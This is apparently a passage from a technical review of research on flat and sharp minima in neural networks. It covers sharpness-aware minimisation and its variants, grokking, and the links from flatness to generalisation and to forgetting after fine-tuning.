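Varying more settings does not necessarily solve the problem. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that batch size, momentum and weight decay (in networks with normalisation layers) all affect the amount of gradient noise, just as the learning rate does, so a correlation that holds across all of them may reflect gradient noise alone. This problem does not arise for the BERT models, which differ only in their random seeds, and the correlation among them almost disappeared.

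### The right measure depends on the target

Andriushchenko and colleagues also studied the simple kind of network from the earlier example, in which each slope is the product of two weights. With a suitable scaling of the perturbations, average-case sharpness at a minimum equals the sum of the absolute slopes, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute slope.

Average-case and worst-case sharpness can disagree about which of two networks is flatter. Suppose one network has slopes (1, 0) and the other has slopes (0.6, 0.6). Average-case sharpness depends on the sum of the slopes, which is 1 for the first network and 1.2 for the second, so it is lower for the first, which uses one feature. Worst-case sharpness depends on the largest slope, which is 1 for the first and 0.6 for the second, so it is lower for the second, which uses both features equally. Which measure predicts test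 error therefore depends on how many features matter in the true relation.

They trained 200 of these networks on a problem with 200 features, 90% of which were irrelevant. The average-case measure had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss, while the worst-case measure could show the opposite trend. The formulas assume uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, which is impossible with more features than examples, but in the experiment average-case sharpness still closely followed the sum of the absolute slopes. For real images and transformers, nobody knows which measure would predict test loss in this way.

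### More data, smaller basins

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko trained networks on different amounts of data and estimated the volume of each network's basin from 500 random directions, scaled to the size of the weights, with a loss threshold of 0.1. They measured every network on the same small training set, including networks trained on more data.

Networks trained on 60 handwritten digits reached a test accuracy of 67.5%, and networks trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7%. Both kinds fit the 60 digits, but on the loss computed from those digits, the networks trained on only 60 had much larger basins. Random steps also went further before reaching the edge, by shortest, average and longest distance. The flatter minima therefore had lower test accuracy. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10.

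A small basin is not a sign of a good minimum either. When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled examples to the training set, the resulting minima also had smaller basins on the original examples, but they generalised badly. Wrong examples equal to about 3% of the original set made a noticeable difference. A small basin may mean that the weights satisfy extra constraints, but it does not show whether those constraints are correct.

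Fan and colleagues explain this by the volume argument. Training is more likely to land in large basins, so it does not find better but smaller ones when data are scarce. Adding data shrinks the basins that do not fit the new examples, until a basin that was relatively small becomes the largest. In their digit networks, the longest distance to the basin's edge shrank roughly as the number of examples to the power −0.18, so 1,000 times as much data cut it to about 28% of its original length. The pattern did not hold on a toy classification problem or on modular arithmetic, where training with enough data found minima whose basins were no longer the largest.

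In experiments that fixed the data and changed only the optimiser, flatness was associated with better test accuracy. Small batches and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the loss at a nearby worst-case point, both led to larger basins and higher accuracy.

### Regularisation that sharpens and helps

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, by Mason-Williams and colleagues, compares networks trained with and without common kinds of regularisation. They trained ResNet, VGG and vision transformer models on three image datasets with ten random seeds. For each seed, all versions of a network started from the same weights and received the training data in the same order. The table gives their averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Lower values of the table's last two measures mean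 flatter minima.

| Training | Test accuracy | Calibration error | Fisher-Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 0.186 | 0.03 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.174 | 0.07 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.108 | 0.11 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 0.096 | 0.13 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 0.077 | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 0.014 | 5.57 | 4,971 |

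The baseline was the flattest and the least accurate. The network trained with augmentation and SAM had the best accuracy and calibration, but also the sharpest minima by both measures. It did best on corrupted images, and its predictions varied least between seeds.

Sharper minima, as measured by the Fisher-Rao norm, did not always have higher accuracy. Weight decay alone roughly doubled the norm without improving accuracy. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, SAM raised the norm from 0.22 to 1.58, while accuracy fell from 61.0% to 60.0%. For a pretrained ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, SAM slightly lowered the norm and raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7%.

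The effect of SAM also depended on its radius, the size of the perturbation it uses. On CIFAR-10, the smallest radius, 0.0025, made the ResNet flatter than the baseline and raised accuracy by about one point. A radius of 0.25 gave the best accuracy, 83.5%, with a relative flatness of 4,876. At 0.5, relative flatness was still above 4,000 but accuracy fell to 62.9%. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that no single level of sharpness is best. They suggest that SAM makes a network robust to particular small changes to its weights without making it flat by broader measures.

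Their general explanation is that sharpness reflects the complexity of the learned function. To test it, they trained small networks to separate two concentric circles of points and moved the circles closer together. All the networks classified both the training and test points perfectly, but the minima became sharper as the gap narrowed. A narrow gap leaves less room for the boundary to move when the weights change, so the weights must be set more precisely. Training on random labels increased sharpness much more, but those networks had poor test accuracy.

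### Opposite trends in the same networks

Mason-Williams and colleagues repeated the ResNet-18 runs with two batch sizes and two learning rates. Their results include both the older finding that flatter is better and the newer one that sharper is better.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Baseline: accuracy | Baseline: relative flatness | With augmentation: accuracy | With augmentation: relative flatness |
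|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.001 | 72.0% | 35 | 88.6% | 2,903 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 76.7% | 28 | 90.5% | 3,735 |
| 256 | 0.01 | 83.8% | 17 | 92.1% | 1,605 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 85.0% | 9 | 92.3% | 2,865 |

Among the four baselines, accuracy rises steadily as the minima get flatter, as in the experiments of Keskar and colleagues. This trend follows the learning rate and the batch size. Adding augmentation to any of the baselines makes the network more accurate but also far sharper. Across all eight networks, the sharper one is more accurate in 18 of the 28 possible pairs, which reverses the trend among the baselines. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, which Mason-Williams and colleagues warn can mislead studies that mix architectures or training settings.

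### Confidence as a second confounder

The largest increases in sharpness may come from lower classifier confidence rather than from a complex function. Adaptive sharpness, the Fisher-Rao norm and relative flatness all shrink as a classifier becomes more confident, and the formulas that Mason-Williams and colleagues used do not correct for this.

Training accuracy, calculated by adding the reported generalisation gap to the test accuracy, was 100% for the baseline, 99.0% with augmentation and 97.7% with augmentation and SAM, so the augmented networks fitted their training data less completely. The SAM series shows the same pattern. Relative flatness was at most 75 for every radius up to 0.05, where training accuracy was 100%. It exceeded 4,000 at radii of 0.25 and 0.5, where training accuracy was about 93% and 65%.

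Their experiment with random labels points the same way. ResNets that had memorised completely random labels for CIFAR-10 had a relative flatness of 47 on the original training images. The augmented network, with 88.6% test accuracy, had 2,903. By this measure, networks that had learned nothing useful were about sixty times flatter than a good one. (The Fisher-Rao norm did flag the memorising networks, rising from 0.03 to 283. The formula contains the gradient of the loss on the original labels, most of which these networks get wrong.)

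The baseline was overconfident, which increases calibration error and lowers both sharpness measures, so part of the link between sharpness and calibration follows from how the measures work. Confidence may also affect the experiment with circles, because a narrower gap could leave networks less confident after the same number of training steps.

### Training away from flat minima

In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) changed flatness directly instead of looking for correlations. They added a term to the training loss that rewards high values of relative flatness, a measure that is larger at sharper minima, so training pushes the network towards sharp minima.

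With the penalty, training accuracy still reached about 100%, but accuracy on held-out data fell from about 78% to 60% for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and from about 43% to 38% for a vision transformer on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Two small language models, fine-tuned to rate the sentiment of sentences, lost six and eight percentage points. When Han and colleagues removed the penalty partway through training, accuracy recovered to about the normal level. They describe flatness as necessary for good generalisation.

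For comparison, they penalised neural collapse, a pattern in which the hidden features of each class cluster tightly around one point. This did not reduce accuracy, so the damage is not a general result of adding a penalty.

Several details weaken the claim of necessity:

- **The recovery had other possible causes.** When they removed the penalty, Han and colleagues also raised the learning rate, tenfold in the CIFAR-10 experiment, and introduced weight decay.
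- **Mild penalties did little harm.** With a penalty one tenth as strong, relative flatness stayed high on CIFAR-10, but accuracy was only slightly below normal.
- **The penalty also targets confidence.** Their formula multiplies the squared size of the output weights by the squared length of the features and by one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. It is therefore largest when the weights are large and the probabilities are even.

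The reported values suggest that the penalty acted mainly through this last effect. For CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues scaled the features to length 1 and capped the size of the output weights at 50. With ten classes, the formula's maximum is then 50² × 0.9 = 2,250, and the penalised network reached 2,210. For the 100-class problem, the cap was 150, and the network reached 22,213 out of a maximum of 22,275. Both networks were therefore almost as uncertain as the formula allows, even though they classified nearly all their training images correctly. The experiments show that forcing a network into this state harms it, but they do not isolate the effect of curvature.

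Han and colleagues also prove that if the features have fully collapsed, relative flatness goes to zero as the output weights grow, even though the predicted classes stay the same.

### Grokking under two measures

In grokking, a network memorises its training data and only much later starts to predict new data well. Because these stages are far apart, researchers can check whether flatness changes with memorisation or with generalisation.

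Han and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division) for a million steps. The relative flatness measure stayed high during memorisation and dropped sharply around the time validation accuracy started to rise. They did not apply their penalty in this experiment, so the result shows that the two changes coincide but not that grokking requires flatness.

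Fan and colleagues found the reverse with basin volume, using simpler networks on a similar task. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, the volume shrank steadily while test accuracy rose dramatically and training loss hardly changed. By their measure, the network moved from a flat minimum to a sharp one as it learned to generalise.

The measures can disagree because relative flatness covers a single layer, here the output layer, while basin volume depends on all the weights. The networks and training setups also differed, so the comparison is not exact. Fan and colleagues suggest that the final network uses a simple rule based on the cyclic structure of the arithmetic. Such a rule can have a short description even if the weights that implement it need high precision, in which case the usual link between flatness and simplicity would not hold.

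### Replies from both sides

Han and colleagues argue that many criticisms of flatness concern older measures, which change when the weights are rescaled, or measures with an unclear link to geometry. They leave open whether the criticisms apply to relative flatness. But the adaptive sharpness that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested also stays the same under such rescaling, and Mason-Williams and colleagues used relative flatness, though without correcting for confidence.

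Han and colleagues have a better answer to the results on dataset size. The theory behind relative flatness predicts good generalisation only if labels stay the same under small changes in the features and the training features represent the whole distribution. Sixty digits are unlikely to represent the whole distribution, so a flat minimum that predicts badly does not contradict the theory. In the grokking experiment, their estimate of how well the features represented the data improved as validation accuracy began to rise. But this defence makes flatness less useful as a predictor, because one also has to know how representative the training data are.

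Fan and colleagues accept that looking for flat minima makes sense when the dataset is fixed. But on their image problems, none of the flat minima they found in the loss landscapes of small datasets performed as well as the sharp minima from training on more data.

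## Does training for flatness improve a network?

Correlations between flatness and test error depend on what else differs between the networks. A more direct test is to train a network for flatness and see whether it improves. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues introduced the standard method, SAM, in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020).

### One step of SAM

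SAM tries to lower the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights, instead of the loss at the weights themselves. Finding the exact worst point would be expensive, so each step approximates it:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the weights θ, on a mini-batch.
2. Move a distance ρ uphill, to θ + ρg/|g|.
3. Compute the gradient at that point.
4. Return to θ and take an ordinary step using the second gradient.

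At (2, 0.6), the two-weight network has a slope of 1.2, and the target is 1. The gradient there is (0.12, 0.40), so with ρ = 0.1 the uphill move leads to (2.03, 0.70), where the slope is 1.41 and the gradient is (0.29, 0.83). With a learning rate of 0.1, a descent step from (2, 0.6) using this second gradient gives a slope of 1.02, whereas an ordinary step gives 1.11.

SAM computes two gradients per step, so it takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. Foret and colleagues motivated it with a PAC-Bayes bound that combines the highest loss at nearby weights with the size of the weights.

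### The original gains

Foret and colleagues compared SAM with stochastic gradient descent on image classifiers. On CIFAR, they gave the runs without SAM up to twice as many epochs, to equalise computation. SAM reduced the error of a wide residual network with strong augmentation from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10, and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a ResNet-152 trained with SAM for 200 epochs had 18.5% error, compared with 20.3% for the best standard run.

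Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) improved accuracy most when some training labels were wrong. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels randomised, ordinary training reached 68.8% accuracy on clean test images and SAM reached 93.4%.

More recent comparisons still favour SAM by modest margins. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Rossi, Campelo and Oliveira, 2026) reports that a ResNet-50 reached 76.7% accuracy on ImageNet with stochastic gradient descent and 77.5% with SAM.

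### Changing the shape of the neighbourhood

SAM searches a ball in the raw weights, so rescaling the layers changes the result. Two variants change the shape of the region.

*ASAM* lowers adaptive sharpness instead, so its search region adjusts to any rescaling of the weights that preserves the function. *Fisher SAM* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2022) limits how far the output distribution may move. Its uphill step is proportional to F⁻¹g, where F is the Fisher matrix and g is the loss gradient. *Navigating Potholes with Geometry-Aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) describes Riemannian SAM, which allows any metric and includes Fisher SAM as a special case.

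The table shows what each method does to the two-weight network when ρ = 0.1 and the slope starts just above 1. The last column assumes very small steps along the curve of minima. Fisher SAM uses the pseudo-inverse here.

| Method | Slope after the uphill move from (1, 1) | Slope after the uphill move from (10, 0.1) | Effect on a² − b² |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 1.15 | 2.00 | Shrinks at a relative rate of about 2ρ² |
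| ASAM | 1.15 | 1.15 | None |
| Fisher SAM | 1.10 | 1.10 | Shrinks at a relative rate of about 2ρ²/(a² + b²) |

SAM therefore drifts along the curve of minima from (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1), but ASAM does not, because adaptive sharpness is the same everywhere on the curve. So some of the flattening that SAM produces can come from moving between weights that give the same predictions.

The exact Fisher version is hard to use because, as *Monge SAM* (2025) notes, the Fisher matrix grows with the square of the number of weights and requires a model that outputs probabilities. Kim and colleagues replace it with a diagonal matrix of squared mini-batch gradients plus a small constant c, which keeps the compute close to SAM's. But the uphill move for a weight with gradient g is then proportional to g/(g² + c). Among weights with gradients much larger than √c, those with the smallest gradients move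 furthest, so the practical method is very different from the geometric idea.

In Rossi and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, Fisher SAM scored within 0.3 percentage points of SAM on all four architectures, and ASAM scored 0.8 to 5.1 points lower than SAM. When the researchers let the radius grow and shrink during training, ASAM came within 0.7 points of SAM or beat it. In these tests, ASAM's results depended more on the radius than on the difference between its search region and SAM's.

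### Do the gains come from flatness?

Foret and colleagues found that SAM flattened the loss. In one network, the largest Hessian eigenvalue at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it.

Two other results from the SAM paper are harder to explain by flatness alone. SAM drops a second-order term from the gradient of its objective, and restoring that term made the test results worse. Computing a separate uphill move for each small group of examples improved performance, although the theorem that motivates SAM concerns the loss on the whole training set. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, networks trained with SAM were often sharper than the baseline and still more accurate.

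In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) asked separately whether the flattest exact fit generalises and whether SAM finds a fit that generalises. Their inputs were lists of 30 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label was the product of the first two. They trained networks with one hidden ReLU layer on 100 examples and measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. They used SAM with one example per batch because earlier theory shows that this version favours exact fits with a small trace.

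| Network | Do all the flattest exact fits generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

(A bias is a constant added to a unit's input. The two kinds of normalisation rescale the hidden values, across the batch or across the layer. The result for batch normalisation also assumes an unusually complete training set.)

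The inequality a² + b² ≥ 2|ab| also explains why the network with biases fails. For each example, the squared length of the output's gradient is at least 2·√31·|y|, where 31 counts the 30 inputs and the bias. With labels of 1 and −1, the trace of any exact fit is therefore at least 4√31, or about 22.3. A network can reach this minimum with four hidden units that compute the true rule, or with 100 units that each respond to a single training example. These two networks are equally flat, but the second outputs zero for every input outside the training set, so it has not learned the rule.

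In a network without biases, a unit responds to at most half of all possible inputs and cannot respond to just one. Wen and colleagues prove that the flattest fits of such a network generalise once the number of examples is somewhat larger than the input dimension.

In the network with biases, SAM reached a much flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay, but it generalised much worse, and its test performance began to fall after 4,000 epochs. With layer normalisation, SAM reached nearly perfect test accuracy, even though equally flat solutions that memorise the training data exist. Something other than the trace must explain why SAM reached a solution that generalises, and Wen and colleagues do not identify it. Their experiments cover one artificial task and small networks.

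### Flatness and weight decay in grokking

Weight decay may be what separates the solutions. Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, trained small transformers on modular addition, a standard grokking task. SAM alone made the networks much flatter, but they kept memorising. They generalised when trained with weight decay alone, and adding SAM reduced the number of epochs this took to as little as a quarter. Each SAM step needs two gradients, so the saving in computation is at most twofold.

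Harwani explains the role of weight decay with the same product-of-two-inputs task. At the scale where both networks reach the minimum trace, with 30 inputs and 100 examples, the squared length of the weights is about 485,000 for the memorising network and 68 for the four-unit network. Weight decay therefore strongly favours the four-unit network, even though both have the same trace.

To explain the acceleration, Harwani proves that some memorising solutions are stable under gradient descent but unstable under SAM. Near an exact fit, SAM behaves as if each Hessian eigenvalue e were e + γe², where γ grows with the radius, so it reaches the stability limit at a smaller eigenvalue. This explains how training might leave a memorising solution but not why it ends at a generalising one. The memorising network's trace is spread evenly over 100 eigenvalues, so its largest eigenvalue is the smallest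 possible for that trace. Any setting that makes the memorising network unstable also makes the generalising network unstable at the same scale.

These results show that flatness is not sufficient for generalisation in this task. They do not by themselves refute Han and colleagues' claim that flatness is necessary, although Harwani also reports sharp networks that generalise.

### When sharpness-aware training is worse

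Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, prove that seeking flatness can do harm even in convex problems, which have no poor local minima. They assume that the loss is smooth and never negative, and that it is zero everywhere within a distance c of some point.

Their first example shows how a perfectly flat minimum can generalise badly. Each training example is a list of 2ⁿ coin flips, where n is the number of examples, and there is one weight per flip. A weight costs nothing on an example whose flip is 0. With 10 examples and 1,024 weights, there is a 63% chance that some weight has a 0 in every training example. Setting that weight to 1 leaves the training loss at zero, but about half of new examples penalise it. One extra weight counts in every example. The loss ignores the first c units of distance and then grows quadratically, so both of these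 points fit the training data exactly:

- **Flat:** the unpenalised weight is 1 and the rest are 0. The training loss is zero everywhere within c, and for c = 0.1 the average loss on new data is about 0.20.
- **Sharp:** the extra weight is c and the rest are 0. A small increase in that weight raises the loss at once, but the loss on new data is exactly zero.

They then analyse three methods:

- **Exact minimisation** picks any weights that minimise the worst loss within ρ. It may return the flat point above.
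- **Gradient descent on the worst nearby loss** finds a flat minimum quickly when ρ is close to c, but that minimum can still generalise badly.
- **SAM** lowers the training loss just as fast, but it may stop at a sharp minimum.

A loss with one weight x illustrates the last result. The loss is zero between −0.5 and 0.5 and ½(|x| − 0.5)² outside. With ρ and the learning rate both 0.1, SAM starting at 0.55 stops at 0.498, just inside the flat region. The gradient there is zero, so step 2 has no direction to follow. The worst loss within 0.1 of that point is still positive, and gradient descent on the exact worst loss would continue towards 0.4.

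The bad cases are losses in which each uphill move pushes the weights a small distance in a new direction that the training data do not penalise. After T steps of size ηρ in perpendicular directions, the weights have moved ηρ√T. The loss on new data is then at least of order η²ρ²T for SAM when c is zero, and η²(ρ − c)²T for gradient descent on the worst loss.

They also prove upper bounds on the expected loss on new data. With smoothness β and as many steps as examples, the bound for ordinary gradient descent is of order β/n. For both sharpness-aware methods, the bound has an additional term of order βρ²n, provided ρ exceeds c by no more than about 1/√n. Ignoring constants, this term is no larger than β/n only if ρ is at most about 1/n. For 50,000 examples that is 0.00002, far below the usual radius of 0.05, so we can conclude almost nothing from the bound about SAM as people use it.

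These constructions are worst cases that require specific losses and step sizes, and a number of weights exponential in the number of training examples. Schliserman and colleagues stress that sharpness-aware methods need not do worse than gradient descent in general. A convex loss also has one connected set of minima, so the constructions do not test the idea that SAM helps networks by steering them out of narrow valleys and into wide ones. They do rule out any general theorem that derives good generalisation from flatness alone, since such a theorem would have to hold for convex losses too.

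### Effects on what a network learns

SAM also changes the order in which a network learns features, which may explain some of its benefit. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, studied classifiers in which each slope is a product of one or more weights. SAM and gradient descent end at the same classifier when each slope has one weight, but can take very different paths when each has two.

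Suppose there is one training example with features 1 and 2, and the two weights of each slope are equal. Apart from a common factor that affects only speed, gradient descent makes the weights of a feature of size μ grow at a relative rate μ, so the larger feature grows faster. SAM's uphill move first shrinks the weights, in proportion to μ, and the rate becomes

μ·(1 − ρμ/G),

where G is the length of the gradient without the common factor. When G = 2ρ, the rates are 0.5 for the smaller feature and 0 for the larger. When G = 10ρ, they are 0.9 and 1.6. G increases as the weights grow, so the network relies on the minor feature first and the major one later. If the loss goes to zero, SAM eventually reaches the same direction as gradient descent, but practical training stops before that.

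A variant that moves every weight by exactly ρ has a more lasting effect. Moon and colleagues prove that a slope goes to zero if its two weights start below ρ. If only the minor feature's weights start above ρ, the classifier ends up using the minor feature alone.

*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in a simplified attention model without the softmax. In this model, gradient descent learns the strongest feature first and then the others one at a time. In the paper's equations, SAM slows the early learning of every feature but brings the learning times closer together in relative terms.

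They then tried to get the same benefit without SAM. They used a small model to identify training examples whose loss falls late, and repeated or augmented those examples when fine-tuning larger language models. This raised accuracy on mathematical problems by up to 18% in relative terms with the standard optimisers AdamW and Muon. The result supports the idea that learning neglected features helps, but it doesn't show that SAM works for that reason.

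### Sharpness-aware pre-training and forgetting

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a language model loses when people change its weights after training, whereas all the studies so far test whether a network does better on the task it was trained for.

They pre-trained models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens of web text, using AdamW or SAM with a radius of 0.05. They then fine-tuned each model on five datasets, including code, mathematics and instructions, at many learning rates. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on the original web text, and compared models that reached the same loss on the new task.

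Fine-tuning the most heavily pre-trained 60-million-parameter model on code raised its loss on the original training data by about 0.5 after pre-training with AdamW and 0.1 after pre-training with SAM. SAM's advantage grew with the amount of pre-training, although the SAM models had a similar or slightly worse loss before fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues also compared models with equal loss before fine-tuning, and SAM still led to less forgetting, so slower training does not explain the result.

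Rounding heavily pre-trained models to 4 bits per weight also did about half as much damage, or less, with SAM. Using SAM only for the last 10% of training, while the learning rate decays, kept much of the benefit and added only about 10% to the training compute.

Raising the peak learning rate of AdamW, which also tends to keep training in flatter regions, had a similar effect. Forgetting kept falling as the rate rose, even past the value that gave the best base model. Shortening the final decay of the learning rate also reduced forgetting. The shortest decay tested, 5% of training, led to the least forgetting, while a decay of 20% gave the best base model.

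For a larger test, they continued training OLMo-2-1B, a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, on 50 billion more with either AdamW or SAM. Average benchmark scores were 43.2 with AdamW and 42.9 with SAM. After fine-tuning, the SAM version lost 31% less on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on an instruction dataset. The study reports no improvement on a fourth dataset, about music. With 4-bit rounding, the SAM version lost 40% less.

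### Directional sharpness

If fine-tuning moves the weights by a vector Δ, and the gradient of the original loss is close to zero, that loss rises by about

½·|Δ|²·κ, with κ = ΔᵀHΔ/|Δ|².

H is the Hessian of the pre-training loss, and κ is the directional sharpness, the curvature along the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights. At (1, 1) in the two-weight network, κ is 2 if both weights increase by the same amount and 0 if one increases as much as the other decreases. The ordinary sharpness, 2, is the curvature in the steepest-curving direction, and fine-tuning may never move the weights in that direction.

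Directional sharpness measures how the loss responds to a later change in the weights, which is a separate question from how well the network generalises. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have the same test error, but adding random noise with standard deviation 0.01 to each weight raises the loss by 0.0001 on average at the first point and 0.005 at the second. The dependence on coordinates is not a flaw here, because rounding and fine-tuning change the actual weights.

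Watts and colleagues measured κ for 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on code. κ rose with more pre-training, though more slowly under SAM, and fell steadily as the peak learning rate increased. The direction Δ depends on both the starting model and the new task, so computing κ requires the fine-tuned model as well as the base model.

The formula usually overestimated the actual forgetting, so it works as a rough upper limit. Its estimates were close for small fine-tuning learning rates and short pre-training, but far too high for AdamW models with long pre-training, where SAM had its largest advantage. Lower directional sharpness therefore better explains why SAM helped than how much it helped.
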